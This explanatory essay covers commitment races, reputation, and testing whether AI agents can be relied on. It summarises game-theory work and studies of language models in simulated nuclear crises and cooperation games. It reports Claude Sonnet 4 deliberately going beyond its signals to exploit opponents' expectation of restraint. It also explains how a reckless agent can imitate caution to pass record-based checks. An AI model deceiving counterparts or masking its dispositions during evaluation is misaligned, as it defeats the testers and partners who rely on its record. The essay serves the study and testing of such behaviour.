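States in A's position also benefit from a reputation for recklessness. If B believed that 60% of them were resolute, it would give way to every challenge, including those from cautious states. A threat can also work better when it carries a smaller risk of war, because a cautious A would be willing to carry it out. If pressing on carried only a 10% risk of war, it would be worth −0.1 to a cautious A, which would then press on too. B would expect −1.9 from resisting and would give way. This last result depends on there being only one round, because in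 a longer contest B could raise the risk in turn.

How AI agents handle such contests is an empirical question, on which simulated nuclear crises offer some evidence.

### Commitment races

If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching, the other must either wait or crash. If he cares only about what happens next, he waits. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about what happens next are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, however unfair its origins. When two of them meet, each has a reason to commit first.

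In this kind of race, a commitment can count as first without being made earlier, because an AI agent might predict it by studying the other's code or thinking about its incentives. Once the agent concludes that the other is sure to press, its best reply is to hold back. The more it learns, the more easily another agent's commitment can sway it, so it may prefer to commit before thinking much about the other. It then makes a binding choice when it knows least about whom it will face and what a reasonable demand would be.

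The race to commit is itself a game of Chicken, played earlier and with less information. Suppose each lorry driver must decide whether to throw out his steering wheel without seeing whether the other has done so. If only one throws it out, he gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they crash and each gets −10. If neither does and both stop, each gets 0. These are the same payoffs as at the start of the section, so committing blindly is the better choice only if the chance that the other hasn't committed is above 0.9.

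Agents can end up in conflict even if they commit only to resisting bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish unfair demands but have different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

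For example, the two AIs might have to share 100 hours on a computer. The first can use at most 50 hours, the second can use all 100, and each values every hour it can use equally. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33⅓ hours and the second 66⅔, so each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each AI adopts the rule that favours it, both will claim the same 16⅔ hours and each will see the other as the bully.

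People rarely get into such trouble, partly because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She was in little danger because she couldn't have kept it up. An AI might be able to make such a threat binding by changing its own code, and others might be able to verify the change. It might also have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation.

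One objection is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, before the AI has become that wise. He is not certain the problem is large.

The pressure to commit early also has limits. A commitment has no effect on someone who doesn't know about it, so a driver could put on a blindfold and make it pointless for the other to throw out his steering wheel. But the blindfolded driver would then be acting on his prior beliefs alone, which is also a commitment. An agent that commits early also can't use what it learns later, and this matters most when it knows little. Conditional commitments keep some of this flexibility, but the agent still has to choose the conditions in advance.

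### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

One reply in the debate over Kokotajlo's post was that sensible agents have no need to race to commit first. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide $10 with a second, and neither gets anything if the second refuses. The second agent thinks $5 each is fair. If the first demands $6, the second accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The first then gets just under $5 on average, which is less than it would have got by asking for $5. The second would accept a demand for $9 just under 5/9 of the time, so that demand also brings in just under $5 on average. Making the demand earlier or making it binding doesn't change these probabilities.

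When someone makes an unfair demand anyway, the second agent gets less money on average under this policy than it would by accepting. It would get $4 each time if it accepted every demand for $6, but it averages about $3.33 because it refuses one in six. It takes this loss so that agents who know its policy will have no reason to make the demand.

In Chicken, a careful driver who refuses to stop for someone committed to driving on will crash. He could stop with a probability just under 10/11, so that the committed driver averages slightly less than the 0 he would have got if both had stopped. But this lowers the careful driver's own average from −1, which he gets by always stopping, to about −1.8. If the other driver committed himself without knowing about this policy, or doesn't care about the consequences, the careful driver gets nothing in return.

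The policy also requires the two sides to have roughly the same idea of what is fair. Suppose the first agent believes it deserves $6. When it asks for $6, the second agent refuses about one time in six. When the second agent asks for $5, the first thinks $4 would be fair, so it refuses about one time in five. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but they still lose many deals. The AIs sharing a computer would lose more. If the first asked for 50 hours, the second would think 33⅓ fair and would refuse about a third of the time.

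An agent could even use refusals to push its counterpart toward its own idea of fairness, by refusing more often the further apart their ideas are. But the counterpart could do the same. Defenders of the policy expect capable agents to ignore such pressure, because giving in would only encourage more of it. Even then, the agents would need compatible ideas of fairness from the start to avoid conflict.

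DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect that of advanced AIs. He also rejects the argument that they will avoid conflict simply because it harms everyone involved. An agent that is confident enough that the other will surrender may knowingly risk conflict, as a driver does at the bridge when he thinks p is above 0.9. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. In the remaining cases, agreements could reduce the damage from each refusal.

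### Types of counterpart that the agent hasn't imagined

An agent can make a commitment that is sensible given everything it has thought of and still have overlooked an important possibility. Suppose Alice arrives at the bridge second and can see whether the other driver has stopped. He moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She can commit to driving on whatever he does, or plan to give way if he doesn't stop.

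A Normal driver predicts Alice's policy and makes the best reply to it. If Alice will give way, he drives on and she gets −1. If she has committed to driving on, he stops and she gets 1. So she should commit when facing Normal drivers.

A Crazy driver always drives on. He may be rational but have unusual preferences or have made a commitment of his own. If the chance of meeting one is c, committing is worth (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c to Alice. Giving way is worth −1 against either type, so she should commit only if c is below 2/11. This equals the critical risk because she is again comparing a certain loss of 1 with a gamble between winning 1 and losing 10. If a collision meant a loss of 100, the limit would be 2/101, or about 2%.

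Now suppose Alice has never considered that Crazy drivers exist. She commits to driving on and expects every driver to stop. Then she sees one coming at her and realises that he may be Crazy. If she keeps to her commitment, she crashes. If she does what is best from that moment on, she gives way, but a Normal driver would have predicted this and driven on because of it.

Some decision theorists have proposed a middle course. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best under its original beliefs, even if new observations make another action look better. Under open-minded updatelessness, the agent may correct those original beliefs when it becomes aware of a possibility it had missed. Alice asks what chance she should have given to Crazy drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best then. She doesn't raise that chance merely because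 she has seen someone drive on.

If her corrected figure is 30%, committing would have been worth −2.3, so she gives way. If it is 5%, committing would have been worth 0.45, so she keeps driving, even though the man in front of her must be Crazy, since a Normal driver would have stopped. She accepts that crash because the same policy wins against the other 95%.

Kokotajlo objects that others can profit by acting crazy. A Normal driver who foresees that Alice will settle on 30% can drive on and let her discover that Crazy drivers exist, which leads her to give way. Agents would then compete to shape what others become aware of, and the commitment race would start again in another form.

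Defenders of the idea answer that Alice ends up no worse off than if she had known about Crazy drivers all along. At 30% she would have wanted to give way from the beginning, and Normal drivers would have taken advantage of that too. Others can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo doesn't see why this is any better than ordinary exploitation, since the victim of a threat might also have chosen to give in had she known it was coming. The defenders ask in return whether Alice should refuse to give way even if nearly every driver is Crazy.

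Alice could instead correct her beliefs only when nobody could exploit the change. In this example, she would then always drive on, even into drivers who really are Crazy. The defenders think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

Their answer is only as reliable as the probability Alice chooses, and there is no agreed way to choose a probability for something she had never imagined. If she treats the two types as equally likely, c is 1/2 and she gives way to anyone who acts crazy. If she thinks about how drivers come to behave like that, she might arrive at 1%, and then pretending won't work on her. But when a crash means a loss of 100, an estimate of 3% is enough to make her give way, so the more dangerous the conflict, the less she has to believe the act for it to work.

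## Judging a counterpart by its record

A lorry driver who reaches the one-lane bridge has to choose a value for p, the probability that the other driver will stop, even if the two have never met. He might start from how often drivers in general stop there, from the most dangerous driver he can imagine, or from what he would do in the other's place. He can then revise it as he sees how the other driver behaves.

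### Starting estimates

The share of drivers who stop at the bridge is usually the best first estimate of whether an oncoming driver will stop, as long as he comes from the same population. He may come from a different one. If careful drivers go the long way round to avoid the bridge, for example, the ones who still use it stop less often than drivers in general.

Economists have measured a population rate for one kind of reliance using the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Yan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human games in which the second players returned 37.2% of the tripled money on average. The sender breaks even when a third is returned, so relying on a stranger is slightly profitable on average. The standard deviation was 11.4 percentage points, so a return of 30%, which leaves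 the sender with a loss, is not unusual.

Those figures may not hold for language models. Yan and colleagues tested what 20 models expect the second player to return. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share the second player would return next. They then generated five new exchanges from the answer and repeated the process 30 times, so that the model's expectations gradually replaced the starting data. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns, and Llama-3.1-70B's answers clustered around two different values, so an average describes them badly. A model's expectations of others aren't the same as its own behavior, although GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own returns slightly better than the human figures did.

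An agent that starts from the worst case assumes its counterpart will press. At the bridge, this assumption lowers a driver's payoff by at most 1, but in the assurance game it can start an arms race.

A driver who knows nothing else has some reason to assume that the other driver is like him, because his own behaviour is one observation of how drivers behave. If he would stop, and had thought every possible share of drivers who stop, from 0 to 100%, equally likely, his estimate that the other driver will stop should rise from 50% to about 67%. If he has already watched a thousand drivers at the bridge, his own behaviour should make almost no difference to his estimate. The assumption works best between two copies of the same software in the same situation. It is most dangerous for a careful agent facing a reckless one, and it can make a reckless agent see threats where there are none.

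### Updating on what the counterpart does

Suppose 20% of counterparts are reckless and press in 30% of small-stakes rounds, while cautious ones press in 2%. An agent watches one counterpart hold back ten times in a row. A reckless counterpart would do that with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and a cautious one with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this counterpart is reckless is now

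(0.2 × 0.028) / (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 0.817) ≈ 0.009.

Ten clean rounds have cut the chance from 20% to about 0.9% and raised p for the next small-stakes round from 0.92 to 0.98.

One press is much stronger evidence about a counterpart than one clean round. A reckless counterpart is 15 times as likely to press as a cautious one, but a cautious counterpart is only 1.4 times as likely to hold back as a reckless one, so it takes about eight clean rounds to offset a single press. If this counterpart pressed in the eleventh round, the chance that it is reckless would rise from 0.9% to about 11%.

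The starting estimate matters less as the record grows, unless the agent started out certain. An agent that begins 99% sure that its counterpart is reckless is still 77% sure after ten clean rounds, but only 11% sure after twenty. An agent that begins 100% sure stays 100% sure whatever the counterpart does. So even an agent that plans for the worst case shouldn't treat it as certain.

The agent should choose the assumed rates of pressing as carefully as the starting estimate. If reckless counterparts press in 10% of small-stakes rounds instead of 30%, ten clean rounds lower the chance that the counterpart is reckless only from 20% to about 10%. The agent can learn these rates only from earlier counterparts that it eventually found to be reckless, and it may have met very few.

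### Rare disasters

Some counterparts press too rarely for a short record to reveal it. An agent might watch 300 independent rounds without seeing a press. If the counterpart pressed in 1% of rounds, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of rounds without a press, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such rounds.

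Whether a 1% chance of pressing is low enough depends on the payoffs. If a collision at the bridge has a payoff of −100, a driver needs p to be above 0.99, and 300 clean rounds are barely enough. A driver who crosses a hundred times against a counterpart that presses in 1% of rounds has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

The rounds also have to be independent. If the 300 rounds were 30 situations, each repeated ten times with software that always responds the same way to a given situation, they count as 30, and the bound is nearly 10%. After a software update, the earlier rounds may provide very little evidence about the new version.

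### When the reckless imitate the cautious

The calculation that cut the chance of recklessness from 20% to 0.9% assumed that reckless counterparts behave recklessly while the stakes are small. But a reckless counterpart that wants others to rely on it later has a reason to act cautiously until then. If it holds back exactly as often as a cautious one, both are equally likely to produce ten clean rounds, and the chance stays at 20%.

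The agent may not know whether reckless counterparts imitate cautious ones. The table shows the chance that the counterpart is reckless under different assumptions.

| Clean rounds | No reckless counterparts imitate | Half of them imitate | All of them imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 11.1% | 20% |

If half of them imitate, the figure never falls below 11.1%, however long the record gets, because a clean record rules out the impulsive ones but not the patient ones.

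The mistake becomes harmful when the stakes rise. Suppose reckless counterparts always press at high stakes and cautious ones still press in 2% of rounds. An agent that takes ten clean rounds at face value will put p at 0.97, but if all the reckless counterparts were imitating the cautious ones, p should be 0.78. In an assurance game, an agent with a critical belief of 0.9 would therefore hold back when it should press.

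Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out when imitation is worthwhile. Their example is about a reputation for toughness, but similar reasoning applies to a reputation for caution. A chain store faces possible rivals one after another. A rival gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if the store starts a price war. Against each rival, the store might earn 2 if the rival stays out, 0 if the store gives way and −1 if the store fights.

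Selten had shown that a store known to have these payoffs should never fight. It has no reason to fight the last rival, since there is no later rival to deter. The second-to-last rival can work this out and see that fighting it would not deter the last one, so the store gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson changed only one assumption, supposing that rivals see a small chance, say 10%, that the store is a tough type that likes fighting. If an ordinary store gives way even once, rivals learn that it isn't tough, and every later rival enters. With these numbers, a rival enters only if it thinks a fight is less than 50% likely, and working backwards again gives the result.

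1. An ordinary store gives way to the last rival, so that rival enters if it thinks the chance of a tough store is below 1/2.
2. Against the second-to-last rival, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a fight raises the suspicion of toughness to 1/2. If the suspicion was 10%, the total chance of a fight has to be 20%. That is too low to keep this rival out. It would stay out only if the suspicion were above 1/4.
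3. Each step further back halves the limit, to 1/8, then 1/16, and so on.

A 10% suspicion is above 1/16, so rivals stay out as long as at least four of them remain. Even a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough when ten remain. While five or more remain, the ordinary store would fight for certain, just as the tough one would, so the rivals would learn nothing from a fight and their estimate would stay at 10%.

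A reckless agent that wants others to rely on it can act cautiously. It has the most to lose from acting recklessly early, when many profitable rounds remain, and the least near the end, so its record is the least reliable guide to the last few rounds.

Imitation requires an agent that cares about the future. If the store values a payoff in the next round at less than a third of the same payoff now, it gives way to the first rival that enters. Imitation can keep up the store's reputation even if every rival knows it is ordinary, provided that they aren't sure the other rivals know. Kreps and Wilson credit this observation to Paul Milgrom, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) develop it in more detailed models of how firms compete.

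If the rival also has a reputation to protect, the result is a game of Chicken. In each round, a weak store or a weak rival gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting. An observer who sees a long price war therefore can't be sure that either side is tough.

### Starting small

An imitator waits because it expects a bigger prize later. Raising the stakes slowly can make waiting a bad bargain.

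Suppose a dishonest partner can cheat only once, because nobody will deal with it afterwards. Cheating gains it the whole stake, and dealing honestly gains it nothing. It values a gain next month at 80% of the same gain now. If the stake is 10 this month and 12 next month, waiting is worth 9.6, so the partner cheats at once and its victim loses little. If the stake next month is 20 instead, waiting is worth 16, so the partner behaves well this month, and its good behaviour is no evidence that it is honest.

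In this example, a dishonest partner will cheat now rather than wait for a larger stake only if the stake grows by less than 25% a month. At 20% a month, the stake takes 26 months to grow from 10 to more than 1,000, a long time for two honest partners to do almost no business. A dishonest partner that values next month's gain as highly as today's will wait however slowly the stake grows.

Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studied partners who are unsure about each other and set the stakes together. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because they can make the first stake as small as they like. But the quick separation depends on the partners keeping to their plan. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and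 renegotiation*, found that partners who can revise their plan may also start small, but *Starting Small and Commitment* contrasts that outcome with quick separation.

According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, countries rarely agree to huge arms reductions all at once, because a country that kept its side of the deal would be in serious trouble if the other cheated. Instead, they often agree on a few issues first and add more later.

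In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested the idea with people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma twice. They assumed that some people cooperate if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. According to their theory, the stakes should rise in the second round, but not by too much. A big jump can backfire because it gives a cheat, like the dishonest partner in the example above, a reason to behave well until the jump comes.

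A small first deal can also reveal whether a partner is competent. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) looks at firms that give a supplier in a developing country a trial order before a large project. Imitation is less of a worry here, because a supplier that can't make the goods would struggle to fake a good trial order. But filling a trial order for a hundred units doesn't prove that the supplier can make a hundred thousand.

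### Three language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested the use of a counterpart's record. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model first assessed its opponent and itself, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models could look back at the signals and actions of the last five turns, and further back at times when the opponent had seriously broken its word. They chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.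 Limited use of a nuclear weapon scored 450.

Nine games could run up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. The wins and losses in the table exclude self-play.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, open-ended | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses, with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Actions close to the model's own signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
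| Average error in forecasts, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average bias in forecasts, in points | 6 too high | 55 too high | 43 too low |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games against them. In games with a deadline, the average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200. It used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games against other models, compared with about one in six open-ended games.

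GPT-5.2's opponents kept predicting restraint. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory in the eleventh turn. GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude expected a demonstration blast. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for most of 18 turns, and Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack in the nineteenth. GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes on military targets. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but allows that it may have changed its behavior because of the deadline, without having planned to.

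That nineteenth turn ended in all-out nuclear war, as did GPT-5.2's last move in one other game, but GPT-5.2 didn't choose it in either. Under the simulation's accident rule, any action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. The rule turned the strikes on military targets, which scored 725, and a final nuclear warning, which scored 950, into a full attack, which scored 1,000. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it didn't. Gemini was the only model that chose it deliberately, and it did so once.

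GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake about its opponents that they made about it. It underestimated their aggression by 43 points on average, and 11% of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this explanation projection, arguing that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and so could not recognise that Claude's inconsistency was deliberate, but it could also have been an ordinary misjudgement.

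Claude's record shows how a good reputation at low stakes can mislead. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 they went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent signals and actions but failed to adjust. In at least one case the deception looks deliberate. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude's explanation for a sudden escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses".

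Accidents made the records harder to interpret. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew that they were accidents. The prompts invited the models to consider admitting to an accident, but none did, and opponents mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. An agent that knows accidents can happen should react less strongly to a single press. In the earlier example, one press in the first round would raise the estimated chance that the counterpart is reckless from 20% to 79%. If each intended act of restraint also had a 10% chance of turning into a press by accident, the estimate would rise only to 44%.

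Payne counted 285 conditional threats in the simulations, and opponents de-escalated after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and the two succeeded at about the same rate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

### What these games are evidence of

The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. GPT-5.2 lost games partly because it couldn't win them through restraint. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models' nation or government also faced destruction, so some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior may be a response to those stakes rather than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also expected newer versions to replace these models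 soon, and those might behave differently.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such simulations as wargames, because a wargame puts people under pressure to study human judgement, and language models playing each other can't do that. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

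This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about how presidents would behave, but it matters less for predicting an AI system. Panda and Reddie accept that the games provide evidence about language models, and they praise Payne for making the models reflect and forecast before they act. If aggressive training texts explain the escalation, other models trained on the same texts may share the tendency. It is harder to say how far that tendency would carry over to a setting without fictional leaders and points for territory.

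GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 64% of the time across all its games, including the one against itself, but the rate was 17% in open-ended games and 100% in games with a deadline. The model and the scoring system were the same in both, so comparing the two rates is more useful than looking at the overall one. An agent should therefore keep a separate record of its counterpart for each kind of situation. If it has never seen the counterpart under a deadline, a long record of restraint in open-ended situations is weak evidence of how the counterpart will act under one, and the agent may have to build a test that includes a deadline.

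## Testing an AI agent before relying on it

A tester with access to an AI model can run it through the same situation as often as the budget allows, then change one detail and run it again. Nobody can repeat a crisis this way to find out when a neighbouring state mobilises. If the model's record includes no situations with a deadline, the tester can add a deadline to the test.

A model may hold back in a test for reasons that won't apply when somebody relies on it, such as having a copy of itself as its partner. A good test therefore changes one feature at a time, so that each change can rule out one of these reasons. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games this way with one model from each of five developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20.

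### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player put in. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it holds less, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability r, which the players know in advance. Contributing is the equivalent of holding back in this game, because the player gives up units to protect the group.

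A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If all six players contribute that much, each ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40(1 − r) on average. The two outcomes are equal when r is one half. If r is lower, the group does better on average when nobody contributes, and if r is higher, it does better by reaching the target exactly.

Each player also has to judge the others. Let p be the probability that the other five contribute 100 units between them, and suppose that they otherwise fall too far short for one player to make up the difference. A player who contributes 20 then gets 20 with probability p and 20(1 − r) on average otherwise. A player who contributes nothing gets 40(1 − r) on average, because the pool misses the target either way. The critical belief is therefore

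p* = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 90%, a player needs to be only 11% sure that the others will contribute for contributing to be worthwhile. The required confidence rises to 43% at a risk of 70%, and to 100% at a risk of 50%. The players are in an assurance game when the risk is above 50%, but below that, contributing isn't worthwhile even for a player who is certain the others will contribute.

### Vary the stakes

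Huynh and colleagues ran every model in self-play at eleven risk levels, with ten games at each. At a risk of 90%, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contribute 20 units each and reach the target in every game. A tester who tried only that risk level might conclude that the model contributed because the risk was high. The table shows the average contribution per player at four of the risk levels, and the share of all 110 games in which the group reached the target.

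| | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |

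Four of the models contributed almost the same amount at 10% as at 90%. Grok's contributions varied more, but their rise between the two levels mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% and in none at 10%.

Risk aversion could explain why a player pays 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but only if it were very strong. A player who values money at its square root would still prefer to keep all 40 units and take the risk, since 0.9 × √40 is about 5.7 and √20 is about 4.5.

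What an agent stands to lose also includes future rounds. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) play a game in which each agent attacks or waits, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other waits, second best if both wait, third best if both attack, and worst if it waits and is attacked. An agent that expects many more peaceful rounds may do better by waiting, so the game can resemble an assurance game as long as the agents don't know when it will end.

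When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When Chupilkin told them the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, and 60 of those wars began in the first round. Sonnet started a war in every game with a known end, but in none of its 20 games with an unknown end. Those 20 games alone would suggest that it starts a war in less than about 14% of games.

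*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a sudden change in the last round of ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. An observer who stopped watching after the ninth round would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

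### Vary the partner

In self-play, a model that always contributes 2 units can produce the same games as one that matches its partners' contributions, because every partner also contributes 2. A tester can distinguish the two models only in games where a player contributes a different amount.

Copies of a model also share habits, which helps them in games that reward matching answers and hurts them in games that reward different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people to name, for example, a letter of the alphabet or a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Two players choosing letters at random would match about 3.8% of the time.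 Both gaps between models and people were smaller when the researchers paired different models.

These tasks involved no danger, so any conclusions about shared risks are partly inference. In an assurance game, where both sides need to make the same choice, self-play probably makes a model look better than it would with a stranger. In Chicken, where one side has to press and the other hold back, self-play may make it look worse. But copies don't always act alike. In 25 of the 52 wars in Chupilkin's two-agent games with an unknown end, one copy attacked while the other waited.

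Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten models in single rounds of Chicken, a Stag Hunt and three other games. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 refused to yield in 96% of its Chicken rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always yielded. Two copies of the 8-billion version will therefore crash in about 92% of rounds if they choose independently, but a copy paired with the 3-billion version will never crash. A good result in one game also does not guarantee a good result in another. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest score in the Stag Hunt and the second-lowest in Chicken.

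Huynh and colleagues tested how models respond to others by having each of five models play with five simple programs that followed a fixed rule, such as always contributing nothing or always contributing 4. Four of the models responded to the kind of partner they had, which explained 69% to 92% of the variation in their contributions. The level of risk explained at most 5%. But they seldom responded well. The best possible play appeared in only 186 of the 1,000 games with programmed partners, and in all 186 it was the fair share that the models tended to contribute anyway.

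Two agents can also end up close together without responding to each other's moves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents that all ran on Llama 3.3 70B but had different written attitudes to risk. Each player picked one of nine locations, where a higher number brought a larger reward and a greater chance of attack by a predator. Players chose alone for 120 trials and then in pairs for 60. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result.

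Among both people and AI agents, cautious and bold partners became more alike. People changed more when the gap between them was larger, and they also responded to their partner's latest change. The agents responded to the gap about a fifth as strongly and showed no detectable response to their partner's latest change. The cautious agent also changed more than the bold one, whereas among people the bold partner changed more. On their own, cautious agents met the predator in about 15% of trials and bold ones in about 58%. When one of each shared a location, the figure was about 42%. A cautious agent relying on its own restraint to calm a bold partner may therefore change more than the partner does.

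### Include cases where restraint cannot pay

When the disaster risk is zero, contributing loses the player money and does nothing for the group, so neither fear nor concern for others can explain it. Yet 240 of the 300 players in these games contributed something, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that kept everything.

In a second kind of case, the outcome is already settled. If five partners never contribute, the sixth player can add at most 40 units, and after about six rounds the group is certain to miss the target. After that point, Qwen still contributed another 12.1 units on average and Grok another 11.1, while the other three models almost stopped. Huynh and colleagues didn't display the running total, so arithmetic errors may account for some of the waste.

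These cases test the idea that an agent holds back because it sees what its restraint achieves. An agent that holds back out of habit can still be useful to rely on, perhaps more so than one that recalculates every round. But its restraint may not come when it is needed. Qwen kept paying into pools that could no longer reach the target, yet in self-play 95% of its players contributed nothing in the last round, when the group usually needed the money. Only 2 of its 110 groups succeeded. All 110 would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth move.

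### Mix different agents in one group

Groups made up entirely of Gemini players never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six Gemini players with Qwen, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games. Six players who each contribute 2 units every round reach the target of 120 exactly, so a single missed contribution leaves the pool at 118. When the group needed exactly 2 more units from each player going into the last round, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time.

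A group with five reliable agents is therefore still unreliable if the plan needs all six. A few spare units lower the reliability required of each agent, as being able to survive one defector did in the example of the five neighbouring states. Claude's players usually contributed slightly more than their share, and their groups could succeed even with a Qwen player. One Grok player, which contributes far more than its share, was enough for most groups with five Qwen players to succeed. Huynh and colleagues calculate that changing Qwen's last-round zeros to 2 would have saved 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups with Qwen, assuming nothing else in those games changed.

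A larger group can be more dangerous even if all its members are copies of one another. With three agents instead of two, the share of Chupilkin's games that ended in war rose from 65% to 81.3%. Some of that rise may be simply because a third agent is another possible attacker. But Sonnet, which never attacked in two-agent games when the end of the game was unknown, started a war in 6 of 20 games with three agents.

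The mix of agents may also change after the test. In any one group, the player who contributes least always earns the most on average, unless missing the target makes disaster certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens if agents copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of disaster, groups of the models selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A tester therefore needs to know how operators will choose the agents the model will meet.

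### Reword the prompt

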